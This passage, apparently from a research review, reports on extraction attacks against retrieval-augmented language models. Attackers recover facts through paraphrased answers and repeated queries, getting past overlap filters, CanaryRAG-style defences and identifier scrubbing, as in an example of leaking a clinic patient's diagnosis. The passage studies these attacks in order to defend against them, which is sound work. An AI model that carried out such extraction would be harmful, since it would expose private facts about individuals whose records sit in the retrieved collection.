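Liu and colleagues measured the leakage of facts separately from the leakage of wording by writing three questions about facts in each document and checking whether an attacker could recover the answers. On Qwen2.5-3B, the attacker recovered 40.8% of the facts with no defence and 31.7% with the eight-word filter, even though the filter had removed all the long copies. Adding an instruction to summarise in the model's own words reduced recovery to 14.2%. On Qwen3-8B with only the filter, recovery was 3.3% after one query but 48.3% after three, so a single-query test would have made the filter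 look much safer than it was.

Human judges compared some of the answers with their sources. By their ratings, the filter reduced the share of answers that disclosed a substantial part of the source from 66.7% to 38.9% with Phi-4-14B and from 33.3% to zero with Qwen3-8B. Each figure is based on only 18 answers, so the difference between the models may be partly due to chance.

Xie and colleagues don't consider paraphrase a serious threat to the systems they want to protect, because an attacker who wants to rebuild a collection needs its exact text. Summaries permanently lose details, and the attacker can't easily tell a faithful paraphrase from something the model made up. This argument is reasonable for a publisher, since a summary is a poor substitute for a novel. It doesn't work for the clinic, where an attacker may want only one fact about one person, and Xie and colleagues state that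 CanaryRAG does not guarantee the privacy of any individual fact.

Lowering the overlap threshold would not solve the problem. The earlier paraphrase, "Ms Berg is on a daily antidepressant because of her panic attacks", had a recall of only 0.33, and many legitimate answers about antidepressants could score as high. Comparing meanings instead of words has a similar flaw, as Xie and colleagues point out, because a good answer and a leak both take their meaning from the retrieved text.

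The clinic could instead search each answer for names, telephone numbers and similar identifiers and delete them, as some systems do. That would remove "Ms Berg" from the paraphrase, but if the attacker had asked about her by name, the rest of the sentence would still reveal her diagnosis. Liu and colleagues found only six studies that mainly measured this kind of protection. Three reported a clear improvement, and in two of the six, adaptive attackers still recovered protected information.
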